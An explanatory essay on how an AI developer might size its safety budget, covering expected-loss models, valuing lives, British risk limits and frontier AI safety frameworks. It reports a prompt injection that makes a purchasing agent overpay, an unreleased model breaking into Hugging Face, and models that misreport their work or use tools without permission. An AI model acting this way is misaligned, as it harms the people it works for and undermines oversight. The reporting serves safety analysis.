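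Fixed costs can also push a budget above the ceiling or down to zero. Suppose the example firm has to build a testing laboratory before its other spending has any effect. At its private budget of $4.1m, the firm's total cost falls only from $20m to $18.3m, so it would do better to spend nothing if the laboratory cost more than $1.7m a year. If the firm counted everyone's losses, the $90m budget would save $810m after its own cost, and even a $100m laboratory would be well worth building. A firm that looks only at its own losses may therefore never start a programme whose total benefits far exceed its cost.

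*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) models a stepped security rating that Japan's economy ministry is planning. Companies will be able to earn three to five stars, and spending that takes a company only part of the way to the next star does not change its rating. In the simulations, large subsidies for the three-star rating can weaken the incentive to go on to four. The results come from a model of a scheme that does not exist yet, but they illustrate why a continuous formula can miss how companies behave when customers look only at the rating.

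Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* found exceptions to the ceiling that don't depend on fixed costs. It considered protection that could eventually remove a risk completely, with a formula close to S = v × (1 − z/b)², where b is the cost of removing the risk. If the example firm's risk followed this formula and b were $20m, the first $10m would remove three-quarters of the expected loss. The firm should spend that full $10m, which is 50% of its original expected loss. The ceiling fails because later dollars remove a larger percentage of the remaining loss.

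Gordon and Loeb had ruled out formulas that reach zero, so Willemson changed the curve only beyond the best budget, making it approach zero without reaching it. His budgets could then come as close to 50% as anyone liked within the original rules. They could approach 100% when he dropped a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness. Willemson later argued in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the original rules also lack a condition on how the remaining chance varies with the starting chance.

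The most important exception for security arises when attackers respond to the defence. In Ebel and Mitra's model, a company first chooses its protection, and an attacker then decides how many times to try, adding attempts as long as another one is worth its cost. In one example, a breach would gain the attacker $70,000 and cost the company $100,000, and each attempt costs the attacker $3,500. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the attacker would try about four times and almost certainly get in.

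Once the chance of success per attempt falls to about 4.9%, the attacker expects to lose money and does not try. Lowering the chance from 50% to that level costs the company about $73,000. This is the company's best choice because a smaller budget would leave the attacker with a reason to continue. The original model, which allows for only one attempt, gives a budget of about $12,500. Small changes in the starting vulnerability can also change the best budget abruptly, for example from the amount needed for full deterrence to nothing. Ebel and Mitra use invented figures and assume an attacker who cares only about money, so their result is weaker evidence about political attackers or people who enjoy causing damage.

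### How well companies know the inputs

A company that can defend its choice of formula still needs figures to put into it. *Optimal security investment* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) cites a study in which 56% of firms had suffered at least one material security incident within two years, at an average cost of $5.4m per breach. If the risk is about the same each year, the yearly chance of an incident is about 34%, which gives an annual loss expectancy of roughly $1.8m. The paper also reports that a breach in 2007 cost the retailer TJX more than $250m. At $1.8m a year, a company would take well over a century to lose that much, so a budget based on the average would have been no guide to TJX's risk.

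More recent figures vary just as widely. IBM put the average cost of a breach in 2021 at $4.24m, according to Ebel and Mitra. Parametrix estimates that the CrowdStrike outage cost the average large airline about 24 times as much as the average large manufacturer. Incidents also tend to come in groups, so a year with few of them may be a poor guide to the next. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to cover this clustering.

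When the expected loss is large, an error in the estimate changes the best budget by a smaller proportion, because the example firm's formula takes a square root. If the expected loss to everyone were $4bn instead of $1bn, the best budget would rise from $90m to $190m, and if it were $250m, the budget would fall to $40m. The firm's private budget is more sensitive to errors because it is close to the point where spending stops being worthwhile. Halving the $20m estimate would reduce the best budget from $4.1m to zero, while using the $61m average from the experts' ranges would raise it to $14.7m.

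The effect of spending is the hardest input to estimate. The evaluations that the example firm's finance department rejected earlier would have cost $30m and lowered the chance of an incident from 2% to 1.5%. If spending is only that effective, halving the chance would take $90m rather than $10m. The following table gives the best budget for different assumptions about this input.

| Spending that halves the chance of an incident | Best budget, counting only the firm's loss | Best budget, counting everyone's loss |
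|---|---|---|
| $1m | $3.5m | $31m |
| $10m | $4.1m | $90m |
| $90m | Nothing | $210m |
| $250m | Nothing | $250m |
| $1bn | Nothing | Nothing |

The budget first rises as protection becomes less effective, because the firm needs more of it for the same reduction in risk. It then drops to zero once protection costs more than it saves. So a firm that learns its tests are worse than it thought cannot tell whether to spend more or less until it knows how much worse they are.

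*Investing in Cybersecurity* shows how a manager might work with rough estimates. An imaginary manufacturer sorts its databases by the loss a breach would cause, from $20m to $100m, and by the chance of a breach, from 20% to 80%. For each combination, it then checks whether spending another $1m would save at least $1m. It spends $4m on a database with a potential loss of $100m and a 20% chance of a breach. If the chance is 80%, it spends only $3m, because the guide assumes that the first few million dollars remove nearly all of the risk to the most vulnerable databases. The guide offers "no absolute procedure" for checking such assumptions.

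Willemson also sees no reason to assume that either formula in Gordon and Loeb's original model describes how spending reduces any real risk. Overall trends don't reveal much about this effect either. Iyer, in *Investment in IT Security*, notes that companies' security spending and their losses from breaches had both risen consistently over five years. The spending may have done little, or a growing number of attacks may have pushed up both figures, in which case losses would have been higher without the spending.

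### The 37% rule applied to AI agents

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D), a book released as a preprint in October 2026, applies the 37% rule to AI agents, AI systems that take actions such as placing orders. In one example, a manufacturer lets an agent buy supplies for up to 50,000 rupees an order. A supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone reviews them. If every order were at the limit, the manufacturer would overpay by about 333,000 rupees.

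Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that a company estimate the expected harm from all its agents' actions and spend no more than a third of that amount on controls, such as human review, automatic cut-offs and records that trace each action to its cause. They say a company that spends more is "over-insuring". They mention that Gordon and Loeb's result depends on how spending reduces the chance of a breach, but they don't show that controls on agents reduce risk in the way the result requires.

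The ceiling holds only if each extra dollar spent on controls removes no larger a percentage of the remaining harm than the dollar before it. This condition could fail if human reviewers and automatic filters rely on the same incomplete records, because both would miss the same errors until the company improved the records. The company would also have to be able to spend in small increments, but it may need a complete record of its agents' actions before it can trace a single mistake. If the recording system has a large fixed cost, the best total budget could exceed a third of the expected harm.

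The supplier in the example is also an adversary who could write another misleading instruction if the manufacturer blocked one. Ebel and Mitra's budgets rise far above 37% in this situation. Finally, the possible loss would have to be moderate, as it is for an agent that buys office supplies but may not be for one that controls equipment at a refinery.

The estimate of expected harm also has to include harm to people outside the firm. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an agent's actions affect people who had no part in the decision to use it. In their example, the rival supplier lost forty possible sales. If the manufacturer counted only the 333,000 rupees it overpaid, it would set its spending ceiling too low, even if controls on agents met all the mathematical conditions.

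In the book's own model of human review, the share of actions that a company should leave unreviewed depends heavily on figures that nobody has measured. Reviewing an action costs c, and leaving one unreviewed causes an expected harm of h. If a is the share of actions left unreviewed, the average cost per action is c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa), where β measures how far errors spread from one unreviewed action to others. With β at 1.5, the company minimises this cost by leaving 78% of actions unreviewed if h is 30% of c, but only 8% if h is 80% of c. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters, and call for research to measure harm and the spread of errors in a real deployment.

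## Putting a money value on deaths and injuries

A company whose product might kill people needs a money value for a death before it can use an expected-loss model. The manufacturer whose AI agent overpaid for supplies doesn't need this step because its loss is already in rupees. The example firm valued a death at $13m, and its safety budget depends heavily on that figure because deaths make up most of the loss from an incident.

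### From small risks to the value of one death

Imagine a town of 100,000 people, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard. On average, the hazard will kill one of them. If each person would pay $130 to remove it, the town would pay $13m in total to prevent one expected death. This amount is the value of a statistical life. The calculation for one person gives the same result:

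payment ÷ reduction in the chance of death = $130 ÷ 0.00001 = $13m

The value of a statistical life is what people will pay to avoid one expected death, according to W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the US government's method (Vanderbilt University, *Putting a price tag on a person's life could make America safer and fairer*, 2018). The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose death the money will prevent. The value applies only to small changes in risk and is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. *Pricing Lives* (Viscusi, 2017) lists an hour in a coal mine as a one-in-a-million risk of death. At $13m a life, avoiding that risk is worth $13.

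### Wages and surveys

Most American estimates come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe jobs that need similar skills, so researchers collect data on thousands of workers and estimate how pay rises with a job's death rate, allowing for education, experience and industry. Suppose pay is 65 cents an hour higher in jobs where the yearly chance of death is 1 in 10,000 higher. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns $1,300 more for taking that risk. Each year, ten thousand such workers together earn $13m more, and on average one more of them dies.

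The method assumes that workers know the risks and can choose between jobs. Those who underestimate the danger, or can't find other work, will accept too little extra pay. People who mind danger less than most also tend to take the dangerous jobs, so their wages understate what others would want. Other errors can make the estimate too high. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or exhausting too, and part of the extra pay may be for that. Journals may also prefer to publish studies that find a clear link between danger and pay.

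Researchers can instead ask people what they would pay for, say, a safer car. Surveys can cover retired people and, by asking parents, children, both of whom wage studies miss. But respondents don't have to hand over any money, so they may exaggerate, and many struggle with tiny probabilities. If they would pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and the same to remove a risk twice as large, the first answer gives a value of $13m per death prevented and the second gives $6.5m.

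### Official values in the US and UK

The U.S. Department of Transportation currently values preventing a death at $14.2m, up from $9.1m in 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department updates the figure for inflation and for growth in real incomes, because people with more money pay more for safety. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* sets the value of preventing an injury as a share of that figure, which for a serious injury is 10.5%, or about $1.5m today.

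Britain's Department for Transport values a road death at a little over £2m, roughly a fifth of the American figure. The British value is based on 1990s surveys rather than on wages. Americans are richer than Britons, but far less than five times richer, so differences in method probably explain much of the gap.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two air pollutants linked to premature death. It made the change in a rule on power-plant turbines, GBH (2026) reported. The rule's analysis put the cost to industry at about $22.6m a year but gave no money value for health, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution’s health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*. The agency will still estimate emissions, and says it will not value the health effects until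 it is confident in its modelling.

The EPA's reason was that its earlier methods often gave "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Estimates of how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes are uncertain, but the agency could have published a range. If an analysis gives a dollar figure for the costs but not for the deaths, officials can easily end up treating the deaths as worth nothing. Viscusi told reporters that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented" and would undermine the case for health and safety rules in general (Carrier Management, 2026).

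The table shows how the example firm's budget changes with the value placed on a death. It uses the earlier Gordon–Loeb formula, applied to the loss to everyone, and keeps all other inputs the same.

| Value of preventing one death | Loss to everyone if the incident happens | Best yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $11bn | $37m |
| $3m, roughly the British value | $20bn | $53m |
| $13m, the firm's original figure | $50bn | $90m |
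| $14.2m, the American transport value | $53.6bn | $94m |

### Ranking safety measures by cost per death prevented

A company can also compare safety measures by dividing the yearly cost of each by the number of deaths it expects the measure to prevent that year. An incident at the example firm would kill 3,000 people, so cutting its yearly chance by half a percentage point prevents an expected 15 deaths a year. The evaluations that the finance department rejected would do this for $30m. Suppose the firm is also considering two other measures.

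| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in the chance of an incident | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | $30m | 0.5 points | 15 | $2m |
| Monitoring how customers use the model | $40m | 0.2 points | 6 | $6.7m |
| Delaying each release for more red-teaming | $150m | 0.25 points | 7.5 | $20m |

The firm can rank these measures without valuing a life, but it needs a value to decide how far down the list to go. At $14.2m it would pay for the evaluations and the monitoring but not the delay. It should also subtract the other losses that each measure avoids. For the delay, these come to $27.5m a year, which lowers the cost per death to $16.3m, still above the limit. For the evaluations they come to $55m, so the firm should buy them even if it ignores the deaths altogether. (British safety law asks for more, because an employer can refuse a precaution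 only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.)

The table treats each measure as if the firm bought it alone. If monitoring mostly catches problems that the evaluations have already found, adding it will prevent fewer than six deaths.

### The Ford Pinto memorandum

The best-known attempt by a company to price deaths is a Ford memorandum from 1973. In the popular account, Ford chose not to fix the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car launched in 1970, because it calculated that compensating burned victims and their families would cost less. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the memorandum famous, and a companion page, *11 vs burn death* (1977), reproduced its figures.

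| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36m |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1m |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5m |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5m** |
| **Cost of modifying cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137m** |

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected the popular account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's safety staff wrote the memorandum for the federal road safety regulator, the NHTSA, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks. It covered cars and light trucks sold in the United States by all manufacturers, and it dealt with fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto lawsuits concerned rear-end collisions. The $200,000 value was the regulator's own estimate of what a road death cost society. When Ford's staff wrote the memorandum,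 the Pinto had been on sale for about three years, so the memorandum could not have determined the original design.

Some later copies changed the figures in ways that fit the popular story. The Spokesman-Review printed a version that describes the values as out-of-court settlements, so they appear to estimate Ford's legal bills rather than society's losses.

Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford of blame for the car. Crash tests in 1970 showed that the fuel system was vulnerable at fairly low speeds, and Ford tried several modifications before keeping a conventional tank in the usual place. But Mother Jones' estimate of at least 500 burn deaths was far too high, as the NHTSA counted 27 deaths in its investigation.

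The memorandum's greatest weakness was probably its value of $200,000 per death, which mostly measured a victim's lost earnings rather than what people would pay to avoid the risk. With the other figures unchanged, the modification would have been worth its cost if each death had been valued at more than about $690,000. Today's value of $14.2m is roughly $2m in 1973 prices, which would raise the total benefit to about $370m. People were poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but the $2m could fall by almost two-thirds before the cost exceeded the benefit. A better value for a life would therefore have supported the rule that Ford was opposing.

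### Consent and the people who bear the risk

Even if the value is correct, there is a moral objection to using the calculation in place of asking people whether they accept the risk. A miner who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has accepted the risk, at least if he knows the danger and has other options, but a passenger in a Pinto had not. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi argues that informed customers push companies towards the right level of safety through their choice of products. He limits the argument to people who take part in the transaction, and looks to government regulation for hazards that markets don't price, such as pollution. Most of the people the example firm might kill are outside the transaction, like the neighbours of a polluting factory.

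The $130 in the town example is what people would pay to remove a risk. Many would want more than that to let a company expose them to the same risk, and some would refuse at any price. A company that decides against a precaution usually pays nothing to the people left at risk. It can therefore use the value of a statistical life to judge how serious a harm is, but not as permission to impose it.

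Adding up expected deaths also hides how the risk is spread across people. A 1 in 100,000 risk to 100,000 people and a 1 in 10 risk to ten people both come to one expected death, which the method values at $13m. The ten people would almost certainly want more protection than that sum suggests, because the value comes from choices about small risks. Multiplying the same figure by the world's population to price human extinction takes it even further from those small risks.

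Income raises a similar problem. Poor people cannot afford to pay as much for safety, so separate values for rich and poor would make it cheaper to endanger the poor. Governments avoid this at home by using one national figure. An AI developer with users in many countries still has to decide whether a death in a poor country counts for less than one in the United States. The developer cannot settle this with wage studies, because counting the deaths equally is a moral choice.

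### The value implied by a refusal

The usual reply to these objections is that organisations put a price on lives whether or not they write it down. The Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of Viscusi's book, points out that courts and juries have done so for centuries. If the example firm's directors refuse to spend $30m on evaluations that they expect to prevent 15 deaths, they are valuing the prevention of each death at less than $2m. An unstated value can also vary from one decision to the next. The directors might refuse the evaluations but spend $60m on other precautions that prevent three deaths, or $20m per death. Moving half of that money to the evaluations would prevent 15 deaths instead of 1.5.

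This is a strong argument for stating the value, since a firm that never states it is unlikely to notice such a mistake. The argument doesn't settle the question of consent, because someone who believes that strangers have a right not to face the risk will object to the decision whether or not anyone states the value. The implied value can also be misleading, because the directors may have refused out of doubt that the evaluations would work. If they expected only half the effect, their refusal would be consistent with any value up to $4m.

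### How juries treat a written calculation

Companies have a practical reason not to state the value, because juries may punish them for weighing safety against cost. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8bn in punitive damages after a fire in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu severely burned its passengers. According to Viscusi, the award was so large partly because the company had compared the cost of design changes with the risk of burns. Another jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250m after a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. A new latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi suggests that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the death of a particular child, and ignore how unlikely the accident was. Judges later cut the General Motors award to about $1.1bn and threw out the Chrysler award.

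Viscusi tested how jurors respond by giving almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service different versions of a car accident case. In some versions the company had analysed the risk beforehand, and the quality of the analysis varied. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, according to the published abstract, and analyses made them more frequent, according to the working-paper abstract. Companies that used a higher value of life also faced larger penalties. Viscusi attributes this to jurors using the value as a starting point for the award, so a company that had valued a life at $4m could face a smaller penalty than one that had used the more protective official figure.

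The participants answered a survey and did not have to reach a verdict with other jurors, so the size of the effect in a real trial is uncertain. In Viscusi's 2002 experiments, awards also varied with how the defence explained the economics, though jurors were unable or unwilling to follow model instructions for setting damages. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors than jurors. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the hostility unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. His summary of it repeated the claim that Ford had used the analysis to reject an $11 change to the car.

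In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) blames this hostility for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety before its 2014 recall of cars with faulty ignition switches. The mock trials show why a company's lawyers might discourage written analyses, but they cannot show that this happened at General Motors. Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies that analyse product risks, so that they could safely write down what they thought a death was worth. He also argues that penalties for deaths caused by safety defects should start at the official value of a statistical life and could go higher, which would make companies pay more for the deaths they failed to prevent.

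## Fixing a limit on risk first and paying what it requires

Regulators of dangerous industries often decide first how much risk they will allow, and the operator must then spend whatever it takes to stay within that limit or shut down. A company that budgets this way can avoid writing down a monetary value for a death. Viscusi's mock jurors sometimes held such a figure against the companies that used it.

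### The British limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, first set out risk limits for nuclear power stations, then extended the approach to other major industrial risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the general version, which divides risks into three regions, mainly by an individual's yearly chance of death.

| Region | Yearly chance of death for one person | What the operator must do |
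|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

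The upper limit rests on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, however much other people gain from the activity. HSE argues that comparing costs and benefits cannot provide this, because it sets no upper bound on risk. It also accepts the common criticism that fixed limits lead people to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend far more than the protection is worth. It therefore uses a fixed limit for the highest risks and mostly weighs costs against benefits below it.

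A fixed limit also protects small groups who face a large risk, which a total of expected deaths can hide. A 1 in 10 yearly chance of death is a thousand times the limit for the public, so the operator must reduce it or stop the activity, even if only a few people face it.

Few British employers come near the limits. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related trades died at work, a thirteenth of the rate that HSE treats as unacceptable. In service industries the figure was about 1 in 389,000. Most spending decisions therefore fall in the tolerable region, where employers can still take cost into account.

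Limits on individual risk also work badly for disasters that could strike almost anyone. Before any extra spending, the example firm's incident causes an expected 60 deaths a year. If the victims could be any of 300 million people, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 5 million, which is broadly acceptable. Yet few people would consider a 2% yearly chance of 3,000 deaths acceptable. HSE allows for this by considering public concern as well as individual risk. It has also proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

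### Reasonably practicable and grossly disproportionate

The leading case on what "reasonably practicable" means is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), which concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the mine's owner was liable unless he could prove that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). The Court of Appeal held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. He could escape liability only if there was a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", in the words of the judgment that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

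Edwards reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the company to show that a precaution costs far more than it is worth. In the example firm, by contrast, the safety staff have to convince the finance department that a precaution is worth its cost.

SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim and is older than the 1974 Act that now governs workplace safety. That gives employers some room to argue about how far Edwards applies in a criminal prosecution, though HSE still relies on it.

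HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but its inspectors have rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For workers, a measure may cost up to three times its benefit. For the public, the multiple is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. HSE also expects companies to consider how severe a major accident would be, so the example firm should probably use a multiple close to ten, even though the risk to each person is tiny.

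HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says that inspectors normally subtract the operator's own savings, such as lower costs for replacing damaged plant, from the cost of a safety measure. If a company instead counts a $1m saving as a benefit and multiplies benefits by ten, that saving would justify spending $10m. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says that companies may need to count savings as benefits when the plant they are restoring is itself there for safety, and that this can tilt the result towards safety.

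The example firm earlier rejected delaying each release for more red-teaming, because the delay would cost $150m a year and avoid only $125m of expected losses. The British test would change that decision. The cost is only 1.2 times the benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate even by the rule for low risks, so a British inspector could insist on the delay.

The same test gives a total budget. With the earlier Gordon–Loeb formula, the firm spent $90m a year, because the next dollar would have saved less than a dollar. If it may refuse a measure only when the cost exceeds ten times the benefit, it has to continue until the next dollar saves 10 cents:

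αvL/(αz + 1)² = 0.1, so (αz + 1)² = 1,000 and z is about $306m

The chance of an incident falls to about 1 in 1,600 a year. Although the multiple is ten, the budget is only 3.4 times as large as before, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has a stricter kind of target, set without regard to cost. Under guidance on rule 25.1309, which covers the systems of large airliners in Europe and the United States, a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

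Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour from accident records and a guess. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They guessed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

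No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead list the ways each system could fail, trace which combinations would be catastrophic, and calculate their probability from the failure rates of the parts. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is. The regulator has to accept the manufacturer's analysis before certifying the aircraft.

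Software is an exception because it doesn't wear out like a pump, and engineers have no reliable way to estimate a failure rate for it as low as one in a billion hours. Regulators therefore require more rigorous design, review and testing for software whose failure would be more dangerous. This means some of the safety evidence concerns how carefully people did the work, even in an industry known for its numerical targets.

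### A ceiling for the example firm

If the example firm's directors allow no more than one incident in 10,000 years, the firm has to cut the yearly chance from 2% to 0.01%, a factor of 200. In the firm's formula, spending z divides the chance by αz + 1, so αz must equal 199. Since 1/α is $10m, the budget is 199 × $10m, or $1.99bn a year, about a tenth of revenue.

| Rule | Yearly budget | Chance of an incident each year | Expected deaths each year | Loss avoided by the last dollar |
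|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost up to the benefit | $90m | 1 in 500 | 6 | $1 |
| Cost up to twice the benefit | $131m | 1 in 710 | 4.2 | 50 cents |
| Cost up to three times the benefit | $163m | 1 in 870 | 3.5 | 33 cents |
| Cost up to ten times the benefit | $306m | 1 in 1,600 | 1.9 | 10 cents |
| No more than one incident in 5,000 years | $990m | 1 in 5,000 | 0.6 | 1 cent |
| No more than one incident in 10,000 years | $1.99bn | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | A quarter of a cent |

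The loss, L, does not appear in the calculation for the ceiling, so the firm needs no value for a death or any other damage. Its budget would be $1.99bn whether the incident killed 30 people or 3,000. The directors already judged how serious the damage would be when they decided that one incident in 10,000 years was acceptable. Their decision implies a price of more than $1bn per death prevented, because raising the budget from $306m to $1.99bn prevents about 1.6 expected deaths a year. The firm could almost certainly save more lives by spending the money on something else, which is the main argument against a strict ceiling. The main argument for it is that the people at risk never agreed to accept more risk so that the money could save others.

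The firm still has to estimate the probability, and errors in the estimate now change the budget more. If the starting chance were 4% instead of 2%, the budget under the ceiling would double to $3.99bn, while the cost-benefit budget would rise only from $90m to $131m. The firm also needs a way to tell whether it has cut the chance to one in 10,000, and its own incident record cannot show that within a human lifetime.

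*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the three regions of HSE's framework as applying whether or not a risk can be quantified. When a risk cannot be quantified, an inspector can ask whether the operator follows established good practice. This works best for hazards that an industry has handled for decades.

### Limits on what a model can do

AI developers have little established practice to draw on and no accepted way to measure the chance of a catastrophe, so most of their limits concern a model's abilities. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how a developer can set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among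 the features that developers' policies share.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them.

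Under such a framework, the budget rises in steps. The example firm might spend $30m on evaluations for an ordinary model, then have to add $40m of monitoring and a delay costing $150m once a model crosses a threshold. The total would rise to $220m even if the new model were only slightly more capable. A threshold is easier to apply than a probability, but it gives the firm a reason to hope that its tests put the model just below it.

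Reaching a threshold does not always stop a release. GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI still released the model in November 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. How strict the framework is therefore depends largely on the word "sufficiently", because OpenAI decides how much protection is enough.

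A threshold also fails if the developer misjudges the model. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires the monitoring, which uses about 20% extra computing power, for its most capable training runs.

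### Safety cases before the next stage

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them and proposes that AI developers do the same. A safety case can combine test results, engineering analysis and records of how people did the work, so it does not depend on a single probability. It also ties spending to the risk limit, because the developer has to keep paying for safeguards and evidence until the reviewers accept the argument.

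In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train any of the most capable AI models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

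*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for training a model to behave, keeping it inside a closed computing environment, and monitoring it. When staff make the case for a training run, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

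OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the idea at three stages. During research, the company contains the model in a closed environment. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely. When customers get access, it adds protection against misuse. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety-case process slows releases, so meeting the limit requires accepting some delay.

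Reviewing a model in stages can save money, because a developer that finds a problem during research has not yet paid to prepare a launch. Staged review also covers harm that a model could cause before release, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's system differs most from the British one in who decides. HSE's *HID’s approach to ‘as low as reasonably practicable’ (ALARP) decisions* (2025) explains that inspectors assess an operator's safety case and can enforce the law. At OpenAI, the executives who can veto a training run work for the company that wants the model. In November OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access to its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders who publish their findings make a weak safety case harder to ignore, but publishing does not give them the power to reject it.

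### The model that missed the bar

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. thezvi quotes the interview and welcomes the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

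The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A seven-week delay to a model that brings in a tenth of the example firm's revenue would defer about $270m of sales, three times the firm's $90m safety budget. OpenAI probably lost less than this calculation suggests, because customers could keep using the previous Astra and the company planned to reuse the underlying model.

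This is fairly good evidence that a safety review can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will accept a large loss to protect outsiders. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a developer that considered only its own revenue might have made the same choice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

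OpenAI also seems to have decided whether to release each model by comparing it with the previous one. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI held it back. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and OpenAI released it. If each model only has to match the one before, the risk can still grow as models become more capable and more people use them.

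### When the limit becomes expensive

A company that sets its own limit can also change it. Suppose the example firm relaxes its limit from one incident in 10,000 years to one in 1,000. Its safety budget falls from $1.99bn to $190m a year. Its own expected loss rises by only $900,000, while outsiders' expected loss rises by about $44m. The stricter the limit, the more the firm gains by relaxing it, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when a rival is about to overtake the firm.

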